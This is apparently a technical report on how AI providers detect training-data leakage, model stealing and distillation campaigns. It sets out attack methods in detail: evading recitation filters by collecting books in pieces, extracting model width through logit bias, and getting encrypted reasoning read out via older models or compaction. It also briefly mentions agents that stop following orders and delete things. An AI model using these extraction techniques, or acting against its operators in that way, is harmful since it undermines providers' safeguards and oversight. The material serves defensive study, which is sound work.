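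Ippolito and colleagues saved more space by indexing only repeated text, which models are much more likely to memorise. For the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection, this reduced the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. The smaller filter can miss leaks of text that occurs only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested the open model Comma on passages from its training data. Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 48.5% of attempts when the passage occurred at least ten times, and in only 0.9% when it occurred once. But 938 of the 1,000 passages occurred once, so together they still produced about two-fifths of the leaks. An index of repeated n-grams would catch some of these leaks, because a passage that occurs once can contain phrases that occur often.

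False positives also add up over an answer. With an error rate of 1% per lookup, a 50-token answer has about a 40% chance of at least one false match. In MemFree, a false match rules out only one word choice. A filter that blocks whole answers would wrongly block too many if it acted on single matches, so it has to require a run of them. An exact 50-token copy contains 41 overlapping ten-token n-grams, and 41 false matches in a row will practically never happen.

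### Filters in commercial products

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a filter that users can switch on or off. As GitHub described it in 2022, the filter compares each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub. If it finds a match or near match of about 150 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, Copilot does not show the suggestion. At the time, GitHub had not published the exact method.

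Google's Gemini API can stop an answer because of "recitation". In 2025, after several requests to continue, Ahmed and colleagues received an empty answer with a link to documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material. They found settings that made these stops less frequent, and then recovered 76.8% of the *Harry Potter* book. With Claude, shorter answers were enough to avoid refusals. Checking each answer separately is therefore weak protection for a long work, because a user can collect it in pieces.

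Software built on the API may treat an empty answer as a technical fault and automatically repeat the request. Developers should record recitation stops separately from network errors. Providers should too, because dozens of stops on one account are worth investigating.

### Matches that are not leaks

A filter needs a minimum match length. Nasr and colleagues based theirs on news articles written after the training data was collected, which a model could not have memorised. Apart from direct quotations, the longest overlap between these articles and the older text was 25 tokens. They doubled that to 50 tokens, or about 37 words, which Cooper describes as the field's standard for claiming extraction. A provider's filter may need a different threshold, because researchers want to be sure that a match proves memorisation, while a provider may also want to stop shorter copies.

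MemFree's ten-token limit is strict enough to block "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." To estimate how much the limit would interfere with ordinary text, Ippolito and colleagues looked up the reference answers from standard language tests in their index. In a test on summarising US bills, 88.6% of the summaries contained at least one match, often the official name of a law. Only 3% of the n-grams in those summaries matched, and about a third of these matches were probably false positives, which the Bloom filter produced at a rate of around 1%.

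The problem was much worse in other languages. In a set of Russian texts, 42.9% of the n-grams matched, and almost every text contained at least one match. The software that split text into tokens was designed for English and broke words in other languages into many small pieces, so ten tokens might cover only a word or two. A provider that tests its filter only in English could make the model nearly unusable for customers who use other languages.

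Replacing a token can do more harm than blocking an answer. If someone asks for a contract clause or the wording of a statute, a substitution produces a misquotation without warning. Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving acceptable sources, such as Wikipedia and legal documents, out of the index, and using longer n-grams.

Users supply some of the matching text. A person who pastes in a published article and asks the model to correct its spelling will get most of the article back. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that capable models asked to repeat a text do so about equally well whether or not it was in their training data, so the repetition is not evidence of memorisation. A filter should ignore any passage already in the prompt.

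### Near-copies

Exact matching is easy to evade, and copied text sometimes gets past it even when the user isn't trying to evade it. Ippolito and colleagues switched on Copilot's filter and asked for a famous piece of code from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped before completing it, but when the researchers used French variable names in the prompt, it produced the rest of the code with French names. In other cases, Copilot responded to ordinary prompts by changing a capital letter, misspelling a word or swapping tabs for spaces, and the copied text passed the filter.

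Something similar happens under MemFree. After the filter removes a memorised token, the model may output a close substitute, such as "&" for "and", and then continue the original text. Ippolito and colleagues measured such near-copies with BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases from 0 to 1. Counting every output that scored above 0.75 as memorised gave up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching did. They warn that this threshold is imprecise and may include outputs that a reader would not consider copies.

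Converting both the index and the answer to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation would catch the most trivial changes, but not renamed variables or a translation. Ahmed and colleagues' method for measuring recall tolerates small edits because it joins passages across short gaps, but it requires the text of the book, which a Bloom filter doesn't contain. A provider could combine the two by checking every answer with a Bloom filter and comparing suspicious ones with the full text of works it particularly wants to protect. The check would also have to cover any reasoning trace that users can see.

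### Personal details

A phone number takes up only a few tokens, so a filter that requires a 50-token match will miss it. Detectors for personal data instead look for text in a particular format, as scrubbing programs do before training. Card numbers also contain a check digit calculated from the other digits, which lets a detector rule out nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Finding names and home addresses usually takes a second model trained to label them, which will make more mistakes than format matching.

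The format of a contact detail does not show whether it is private. A victim's mobile number can look like a crisis helpline, and blocking the helpline could do serious harm. The model may also have invented the number, or the user may have supplied it. A provider can check whether the number is in the prompt or on a list of public contact details and, if it is in neither, search the training data for it. If the number appears there next to the same name, it is probably a leak. Otherwise, the model more likely invented it, though it may still belong to somebody.

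Private keys, the secret strings that give access to servers, are easier to detect because their files begin with a standard header. A provider can block them all because almost no legitimate answer needs to contain a working key.

### How a filter can reveal the training data

A filter that blocks training text also reveals what that text is, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. If a filter blocks every n-gram in the training set, any n-gram that appears in an answer was certainly not in the training set. If the model fails to produce a text that it would otherwise write easily, the filter has probably blocked it. Someone who can switch the filter on and off can detect this just by comparing the two answers.

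The researchers used this to estimate when collection of Copilot's training data ended. They took code added to a popular project at different times and checked which pieces Copilot could write with the filter on. It could write all the code added after October 2021, so none of that code was in the index, and that month was probably the cutoff. The test used public code and did no damage.

The same weakness is dangerous when the training data contains secrets. Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter for GPT-Neo and added 1,000 private keys to its index, but did not train the model on them, so the keys could only leak through the filter. By testing possible continuations one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 requests for each. The method was over 99.9% accurate at telling whether a possible next token continued a sequence in the index, whereas the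 strongest membership tests on a model alone do only modestly better than chance.

A filter like this also breaks the guarantee of differential privacy, because whether it blocks a record's text depends on whether that record is in the index, however little the record affects the weights.

To limit the risk, a provider can remove keys and personal details before building the index, and stop users from switching the filter off. It can also index only text that occurs many times, which keeps secrets that occur once out of the index but leaves them unfiltered if the model has memorised them. The side channel reveals little about published books beyond the fact that the developer used them. But if a model is trained on patient records, indexing the raw data could create a worse leak than the one the filter was meant to stop, so differentially private training and careful scrubbing are safer.

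### Repeated requests in the logs

Extracting a book leaves an unusual pattern in the logs. In the *Harry Potter* run, Claude was asked to continue 480 times, and each answer added about 160 words of the book on average. Such a conversation consists of short, nearly identical user messages and answers that together are as long as a novel. Attempts to get past refusals appear as hundreds or thousands of copies of one request with scrambled spelling and word order, most of them unsuccessful. A provider can search for both patterns without an index of the training text.

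On their own, these patterns would also flag innocent customers. People who write long stories with a chatbot ask it to continue dozens of times, and software developers send thousands of similar requests when they test a product. A more specific signal is the amount of text an account has received from a single protected work. The provider could allow any one quotation of 100 words but intervene when the total for one novel reaches 2,000. To do this, the filter has to record which work each match came from. That requires more than a Bloom filter, but only for a limited list of works.

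The provider should keep the total for each account as well as each conversation, because a user can start a new conversation at every chapter, much as Ahmed and colleagues restarted their procedure with GPT-4.1. Someone who spreads the chapters over several accounts would still avoid detection. Cost is no deterrent either, since the Gemini run cost less than many paperbacks. Ahmed and colleagues did not test any detectors, so their request counts can help a provider decide what to look for but not estimate a false positive rate.

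Comparing requests across accounts would make it harder to split an attack between them, but it creates another side channel. Debenedetti and colleagues examined a detector for an image classifier that stored a fingerprint of every user's images and rejected any new image that closely resembled an earlier one. They could tell whether another user had already submitted an image by submitting it themselves, and they were right every time in a test with 2,000 images. A provider that compares requests across accounts can reduce this risk by sending suspicious accounts for later review instead of rejecting requests immediately, since an immediate rejection can reveal what someone else has asked.

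## What API responses reveal about a model

Output filters mostly check the text of an answer, but an API response can contain several other fields. Depending on the provider and the customer's settings, these may include log-probabilities, a summary of the model's reasoning, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning trace, and tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do something such as search a database. All of these fields have good uses for customers, but they can also help people copy the model, and providers have restricted several of them since 2024.

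### Solving for a model's weights

In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML ran services that trained small predictive models on a customer's data. Some let the customer charge other people for predictions, a business that depends on nobody copying the model. But each prediction came with a precise confidence score, and *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that people could use these scores to copy the whole model.

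The simplest case is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability. With two inputs, the confidence score is:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Anyone can undo the last step:

ln(confidence ÷ (1 − confidence)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Whoever queries the model chooses x₁ and x₂ and sees the score, so only w₁, w₂ and b are unknown, and three queries are enough to find them. If the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return scores of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378, the log-odds of those scores are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so b is 0.5, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −1. For a model with d inputs, this method takes d + 1 queries.

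Tramèr and colleagues tested copying on models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied two Amazon models by solving equations, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries. That method doesn't work on BigML's decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of branching questions, but the scores helped show which branch an input had followed. The researchers copied one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

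The obvious defence was to return the prediction without the score. The researchers could still make copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding scores has also made language models harder to copy without preventing it.

### Finding the width of a language model

Nobody can solve for all of a large language model's weights in this way. It has billions of them, separated by many non-linear steps, and users can send it only whole tokens, not arbitrary numbers. Its final layer, however, is a single matrix. The model condenses what it has computed about the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, multiplies this by the matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

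The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to find the length of the hidden state, also called the model's width, which companies usually keep secret. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, whose final layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). If a prompt produces the hidden state (3, 1), the fourth token's score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Three prompts might give these scores:

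| Prompt | Hidden state | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row of scores is exactly twice the first minus the second, and the scores for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two rows. This would not happen if the model had a width of three or four, so an outsider who sees only the scores, and not the hidden states, can conclude that the width is two.

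With a real model, the outsider collects rows until new ones stop adding independent directions. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact mixture of the others, so the researchers calculated how much each direction contributed and looked for a sharp drop. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of significant directions stopped growing after about 2,048 prompts. The method estimated the width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768, and further checks showed that the model used only 757 directions.

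The same scores also reveal the final layer's matrix, except that an outsider cannot tell the true matrix from a version with its columns mixed together, because a matching change to the hidden states would produce identical scores.

No commercial API returned scores for the whole vocabulary, but OpenAI's came close enough. It gave log-probabilities for the five most probable tokens, and it had a setting called logit bias, with which users could raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a word out of the answers. A user who raised a few tokens at a time could bring each of them into the visible five and gradually assemble the full list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on its models:

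| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers also chose not to extract those models' final layers. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness, and they published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

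The leak was small compared with the whole model. With a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Llama 1 65B has about 262 million weights in its final layer, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the preceding layer, where the non-linear steps begin, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. A competitor could use the width to guess a model's total size, because wider models tend to be larger, but could not use it to copy the model.

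### How OpenAI and Google closed the gap

Google and OpenAI both limited the use of log-probabilities and logit bias in the same API request. Google made the change after the usual 90-day warning period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, according to the researchers' online summary, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer noticed that logit bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack did not work on its API.

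The restriction raised the cost of the attack about tenfold but did not prevent it. Even without log-probabilities, a user can work out a token's score by adjusting its bias until the model just starts to pick it. Removing logit bias would stop this, but some customers need the setting to keep answers in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. Adding random noise to the scores would also work, but would make them less accurate for everyone who relies on them. A cap on biased requests per prompt would have to apply across all accounts, and comparing requests across accounts creates the kind of side channel that Debenedetti and colleagues described.

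The researchers also suggest misleading the attacker by widening the final layer with extra columns of faint random noise, too weak to affect the answers. They did this to GPT-2 Small and made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers might do better to keep returning a model's scores. The pattern in these scores identifies the model like a signature and changes when the provider alters the weights, so customers could use it to check which model they are paying for and whether the provider has changed it without telling them.

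### Other uses of log-probabilities

Just 20 log-probabilities from a single request are enough to identify the number format of a model's scores, according to *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Software converts scores into log-probabilities by shifting them all by the same amount. The researchers search for the shift that turns all 20 back into numbers that a particular format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. This is a minor disclosure, useful mainly to someone estimating how a competitor runs its models.

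Log-probabilities are more useful than written answers alone for distillation and for finding memorised text. A written answer shows only the token chosen at each step, while log-probabilities also show other likely tokens and their probabilities, so a student model can learn more from each answer. An older OpenAI setting, echo, could return log-probabilities for the customer's own prompt. This let outsiders calculate the probability that the model assigned to an entire passage, which is the measure developers use to test for memorisation. OpenAI stopped customers from combining echo with log-probabilities in 2023.

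OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, does not support log-probabilities or let customers change the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens. Changing those settings could also reveal information about the model's scores. The entry gives no reason for either change. Customers can no longer use the scores to judge how sure the model was, and independent researchers have lost a way to measure what it has memorised.

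### What a student learns from a reasoning trace

Distillation still works without the scores, because a student model can be trained on the text of the answers alone. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single attempt to clone its Gemini model, and that such attempts particularly target reasoning steps. A full reasoning trace is better training material than a final answer because it also includes the approaches the original model tried and abandoned and the mistakes it corrected.

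OpenAI therefore hides the full reasoning trace from API customers and offers them an optional summary instead. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an experiment on how much protection this gives. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest account of the figures.

The teacher was a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, which worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI made two copies of one student model and trained one on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for correct results. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and similar software, and on SEC-bench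 Pro, another security test. It also varied how many tokens the students could use for reasoning, up to a weighted total of about 520,000.

| Test | Reasoning budget | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Largest | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Largest | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | Largest | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
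| SEC-bench Pro | Largest | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 | After | 18.0% | 13.6% |

At the largest budget, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests and at both stages. With a budget of about 16,000, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. This may be because full traces teach a student to reason at length, so it does badly when it has to stop early, while summaries teach a more compact style. The reversal would do little to protect a provider, since whoever owns the copy can choose the budget.

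On SEC-bench Pro, the gap between the students shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8 after reinforcement learning. A copyist with enough computing power to do much more reinforcement learning might make up for some of what the summaries leave out. The experiment used one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to try others. So far, the results support the view that hiding traces makes a copy worse, at least in cybersecurity. They do not show that summaries are safe to release, because the student trained on summaries also improved greatly after reinforcement learning.

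OpenAI chose security tasks because a distilled model may acquire a dangerous skill without the original's safeguards. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gives the same reason for acting and accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of distilling the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models.

### The July campaign

Hiding a reasoning trace takes more than leaving it out of the response. In a long conversation, the model works better if it has access to its earlier reasoning. The API therefore gives the customer's software a copy to send back with the next request, encrypted so that the model can read it but the customer cannot.

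In July 2026, a large group of accounts exploited this arrangement. They moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out in plain text, according to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, stresses that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database.

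OpenAI noticed the first activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 users. By July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. These figures count attempts, not the traces the group obtained. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, but Johnson notes that it published no evidence for this. OpenAI also says it does not know whether all the activity was connected.

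In August, outside researchers showed that older, less capable models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could read out the encrypted reasoning of newer models from the same company. OpenAI responded with new protections, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that they did not cover compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into a shorter encrypted item. The security company Xint found a way to recover hidden reasoning through compaction, though it did not train a model on what it recovered. Xint told OpenAI, which closed the gap on October 23 and paid a $6,000 reward.

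Any feature that passes a hidden trace to a model that can read it is a possible leak, so stronger encryption would not have prevented any of this. A provider has to check each new feature for such leaks before release, including those with no obvious connection to reasoning.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI now checks for attempts to extract reasoning at several points in each request:

- It trains the model to refuse, using attacks that worked in the past as examples, while still giving ordinary explanations when a customer asks for one.
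- A classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories, looks for extraction attempts in the request.
- Another classifier looks for leaked reasoning in the output, including the values that the model passes to outside software in a tool call. Those values go to the customer's own programs, so a trace hidden there would escape a check of the written answer alone.
- The API ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed, and older models with weaker protection cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.

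OpenAI also links accounts into campaigns and bans them in groups.

OpenAI tested its protections by having six attacker models try to extract reasoning. The attackers had only the access an outside customer has, and they adjusted their approach based on the responses. Against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, an average of 54.0% of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation succeeded, as did 22.9% of attempts on the current request. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, the success rates were 0.2% and 0.9%.

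OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five weeks after it stopped the July campaign, and more than half of the attacks on earlier reasoning still worked. Stopping one group of accounts clearly did not solve the problem. The fall to 0.2% reflects both a newer model and better protections, so it does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI has since begun applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra as well.

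At the 54.0% success rate in this test, 16,000 attempts, as many as on the two busiest days in July, would yield 8,640 traces. At the 0.2% rate, they would yield 32, which is too few to train much on. But human attackers may be more inventive than the six models, and Xint's discovery came from a feature that earlier protections did not cover. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and repeat them all whenever they change their defences.

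The protections also make some legitimate software work less well. Many developers shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool call results. With GPT-6.2, such an edit discards the later reasoning, so the model has to work things out again, which costs more, takes longer and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends that developers add to the history without changing it, or use its compaction feature, which keeps the reasoning. As 日本時事新聞 points out, OpenAI did not publish the share of legitimate requests that its defences wrongly block.

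### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic announced its own protections on October 12, including a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports the company's early evidence that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

Anthropic's estimate and OpenAI's 0.2% measure different things. OpenAI ran attacks in a test where it knew the outcome of each one, while Anthropic estimated how much real distillers were obtaining through its own platform. Anthropic's measure is closer to what a provider wants to know, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers switched to a method that its systems miss, the estimate would fall just as it would if they had given up.

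日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, gave a false positive rate, saying it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic also acknowledged that some developers had to change how their software works and that customers pay for blocked requests, which means they also pay when the classifier blocks a legitimate request by mistake.

### The objection from users

Hidden traces also make it harder for customers to supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. He accepts that a model's written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign of an agent going wrong. Someone who reads in the trace that an agent has stopped following orders may be able to stop it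 before it deletes something important, but a summary may leave that warning out.

The provider can still read the full reasoning trace and could monitor it for the customer. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks for signs of misalignment while an agent works and can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers tests of how well observers can monitor the model, including an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Even without the trace, customers can protect themselves by logging every tool call and requiring a person to approve the risky ones. Most of the damage an agent can do happens through tool calls.

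These measures answer only part of the objection. OpenAI's monitoring covers only some requests and runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may already have acted by the time an alert arrives. The monitoring is also designed to detect what OpenAI considers misalignment, so it may miss an agent that misunderstands a company's accounting rules. A log of tool calls shows what the agent did but often not why, which matters when someone has to decide whether to let it continue. Providers could show full traces to vetted customers, but any of those customers could then use the traces to train a copy of the model.

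## Recognising copying campaigns in API traffic

Hiding the reasoning trace makes each answer less useful to a copyist, but the answers are still good training material, so a provider also has to find the accounts that collect them. This is difficult because honest customers sometimes produce the same patterns of requests. For example, a bank with 400 programmers may ask a model to fix thousands of programs, just as a copyist would.

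### What a request log contains

Every request leaves a record with roughly these fields:

| Field | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account and API key | How much a customer uses, and since when | A stolen key comes with its honest owner's history |
| IP address | Accounts run from the same machine or hosting company | A whole office can share one address, and a copyist can rent thousands of household ones |
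| Payment and sign-up details | Accounts that the same person opened | A company may pay for many accounts with one card, and a copyist may use a new virtual card for each |
| Start and finish times | Accounts that run on the same software | A company's job queue can look just like a copyist's |
| Prompt | Topics, repeated wording, requests for reasoning | Researchers testing a model also send thousands of similar questions |
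| Token counts | What the account's use costs, compared with what it pays | Honest coding agents use enormous numbers of tokens |

Only the prompt shows what someone wanted from the model. The other fields help identify who sent it, and are still useful when the prompts look innocent.

Providers don't always have every field. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not keep their prompts. Others reach the model through an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Aggregators automatically obscure details about their users, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The provider may then see thousands of small customers as one large one.

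### Signals from real campaigns

Most public descriptions of real campaigns come from Anthropic, which accuses several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anyone might send that once, but Anthropic describes variations arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider can look for such templates by removing the parts that vary, such as names and figures, and counting how many accounts send the remaining text.

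Copyists also concentrate on the skills most expensive to develop. The February campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and the use of outside software. One had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores a developer needs for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during another campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

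Requests for reasoning are a more specific signal because reasoning is so useful for training a copy. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the first scored 80.4% on a standard programming test and the second 71.8%. Some operators asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes others who asked for earlier reasoning in a different language. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. But students also ask models to show their working, so a provider needs to see the request repeated or combined with other signals.

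Account activity can reveal a copying campaign even when the prompts do not. In one February campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that a single program was distributing work among them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and subscribers whose use is far higher than expected for their fee. Their advisory describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

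A limit on volume catches only some campaigns, as the figures in Anthropic's September report show when divided by the number of accounts:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
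| Moonshot AI, relaying customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account with 860 exchanges a day stands out among personal subscriptions, but not among business customers. Many people have more than six exchanges with a chatbot in a morning, so an account with six a day doesn't stand out.

### Tests on single accounts

In 2019, Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, an early statistical test for model copying that they designed for image classifiers. For each new image from an account, PRADA finds the most similar earlier image that the classifier put in the same category, and records the distance between them. An ordinary user's distances tend to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. People copying a model often used artificial images at carefully chosen distances from one another, which distorted the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when the distortion is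 large enough.

The method doesn't transfer well to text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied it to streams of written queries, where it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copyists.

Even a version that worked on text would have trouble detecting a campaign spread over many accounts. If a copyist divides 100,000 questions among 5,000 accounts, each account sends 20, too few to show the shape of a distribution. Accounts that send more queries can also escape detection. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) simulated campaigns with 50 accounts, each sending as many queries as a typical honest user. Tests applied to each account separately caught a campaign in at most 1% of weeks.

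### Tests on pooled traffic

Liu and colleagues instead judge 1,500 queries at a time, whoever sent them. A small language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the new queries with past honest ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity among the new queries + average similarity among the past queries − 2 × average similarity between new and past queries

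If both sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the terms cancel and the score is close to zero. If the new set contains hundreds of similar coding tasks, the first term increases, which raises the score. The researchers set the threshold by comparing sets of honest queries with one another, so the detector needed no examples of copying.

In tests with public datasets, the detector flagged 0.3% of honest query sets. It caught every set made up entirely of copying queries, 93.7% of those with 10% copying queries and 59.0% of those with 5%. It needs a lot of traffic. In a test on some of the datasets, reducing the set size from 1,500 queries to 100 cut the detection rate for sets with 5% copying queries from 74.4% to 1.2%.

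The false positive rate was much higher on real conversations. Khilar tried the same kind of detector on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The threshold was meant to give a 1% false positive rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The detector caught a simple campaign of maths questions in 60% of weeks. Honest traffic changes from week to week, and honest users can also send similar requests at the same time. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may use one template from several accounts.

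A campaign is therefore visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of honest users. Khilar expresses the extreme case as a formula. Suppose that honest groups indistinguishable from the campaign appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Then no test on the queries can do better than this:

share of campaign weeks detected ≤ α ÷ π

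If a group of legitimate customers sends the same queries as a copying campaign one week in ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the provider can detect the campaign in at most 10% of the weeks it runs. Better software cannot raise that limit, because the two sets of queries do not differ.

Most copying campaigns differ at least slightly from honest traffic. Khilar's most robust detector builds a topic profile for each account, compares it with the previous four weeks of traffic, and looks for accounts whose interests have shifted in the same direction. It ignores the size of each shift, so copyists gain less by mixing in ordinary questions. Khilar fixed the design and then ran it on 17 weeks of conversations that had not been used to develop it. In samples of 64 to 252 accounts, it caught the maths campaign every week. When ordinary questions made up half the campaign,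 it still caught 50–57%, with a false alarm rate of 1.9%.

Those results depend on copyists being a large part of the traffic. In these tests, they made up 14% to 50% of accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. Fifty copyists among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%, far below that level.

A copyist who works slowly can also contaminate the traffic a detector uses for comparison. When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold, the detector treated it as normal, and detection fell from 98% to 32%. Liu and colleagues found that when copying queries made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference traffic, their detector flagged 62.7% of honest sets. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping an older, fixed sample of traffic for comparison, though the sample goes out of date over time.

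Disguising a campaign made it less useful for training in Khilar's experiments. The campaign that was hardest to detect used real users' questions, with extra weight on maths. It almost always escaped detection, but a small student model trained on 3,000 of its questions and answers gained only 2.2 points on a maths test, compared with 10.4 from an undisguised campaign. This result comes from one small student model and one test. The copyist's difficulty was finding enough useful questions that looked natural, but a company that relays its own customers' requests has an unlimited supply of them.

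### Base rates and linked accounts

If 100 of a million accounts are copying the model, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will produce almost entirely false alarms. Even at 0.1%, a detector that catches 90 of the copyists also flags about 1,000 honest accounts, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are copyists.

Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for its reasoning classifier, but that rate applies to individual requests, so it can't be used directly in this calculation. At exactly 0.1% per request, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would trigger one false alarm on average. Closing accounts after a single alarm would eventually remove most heavy users.

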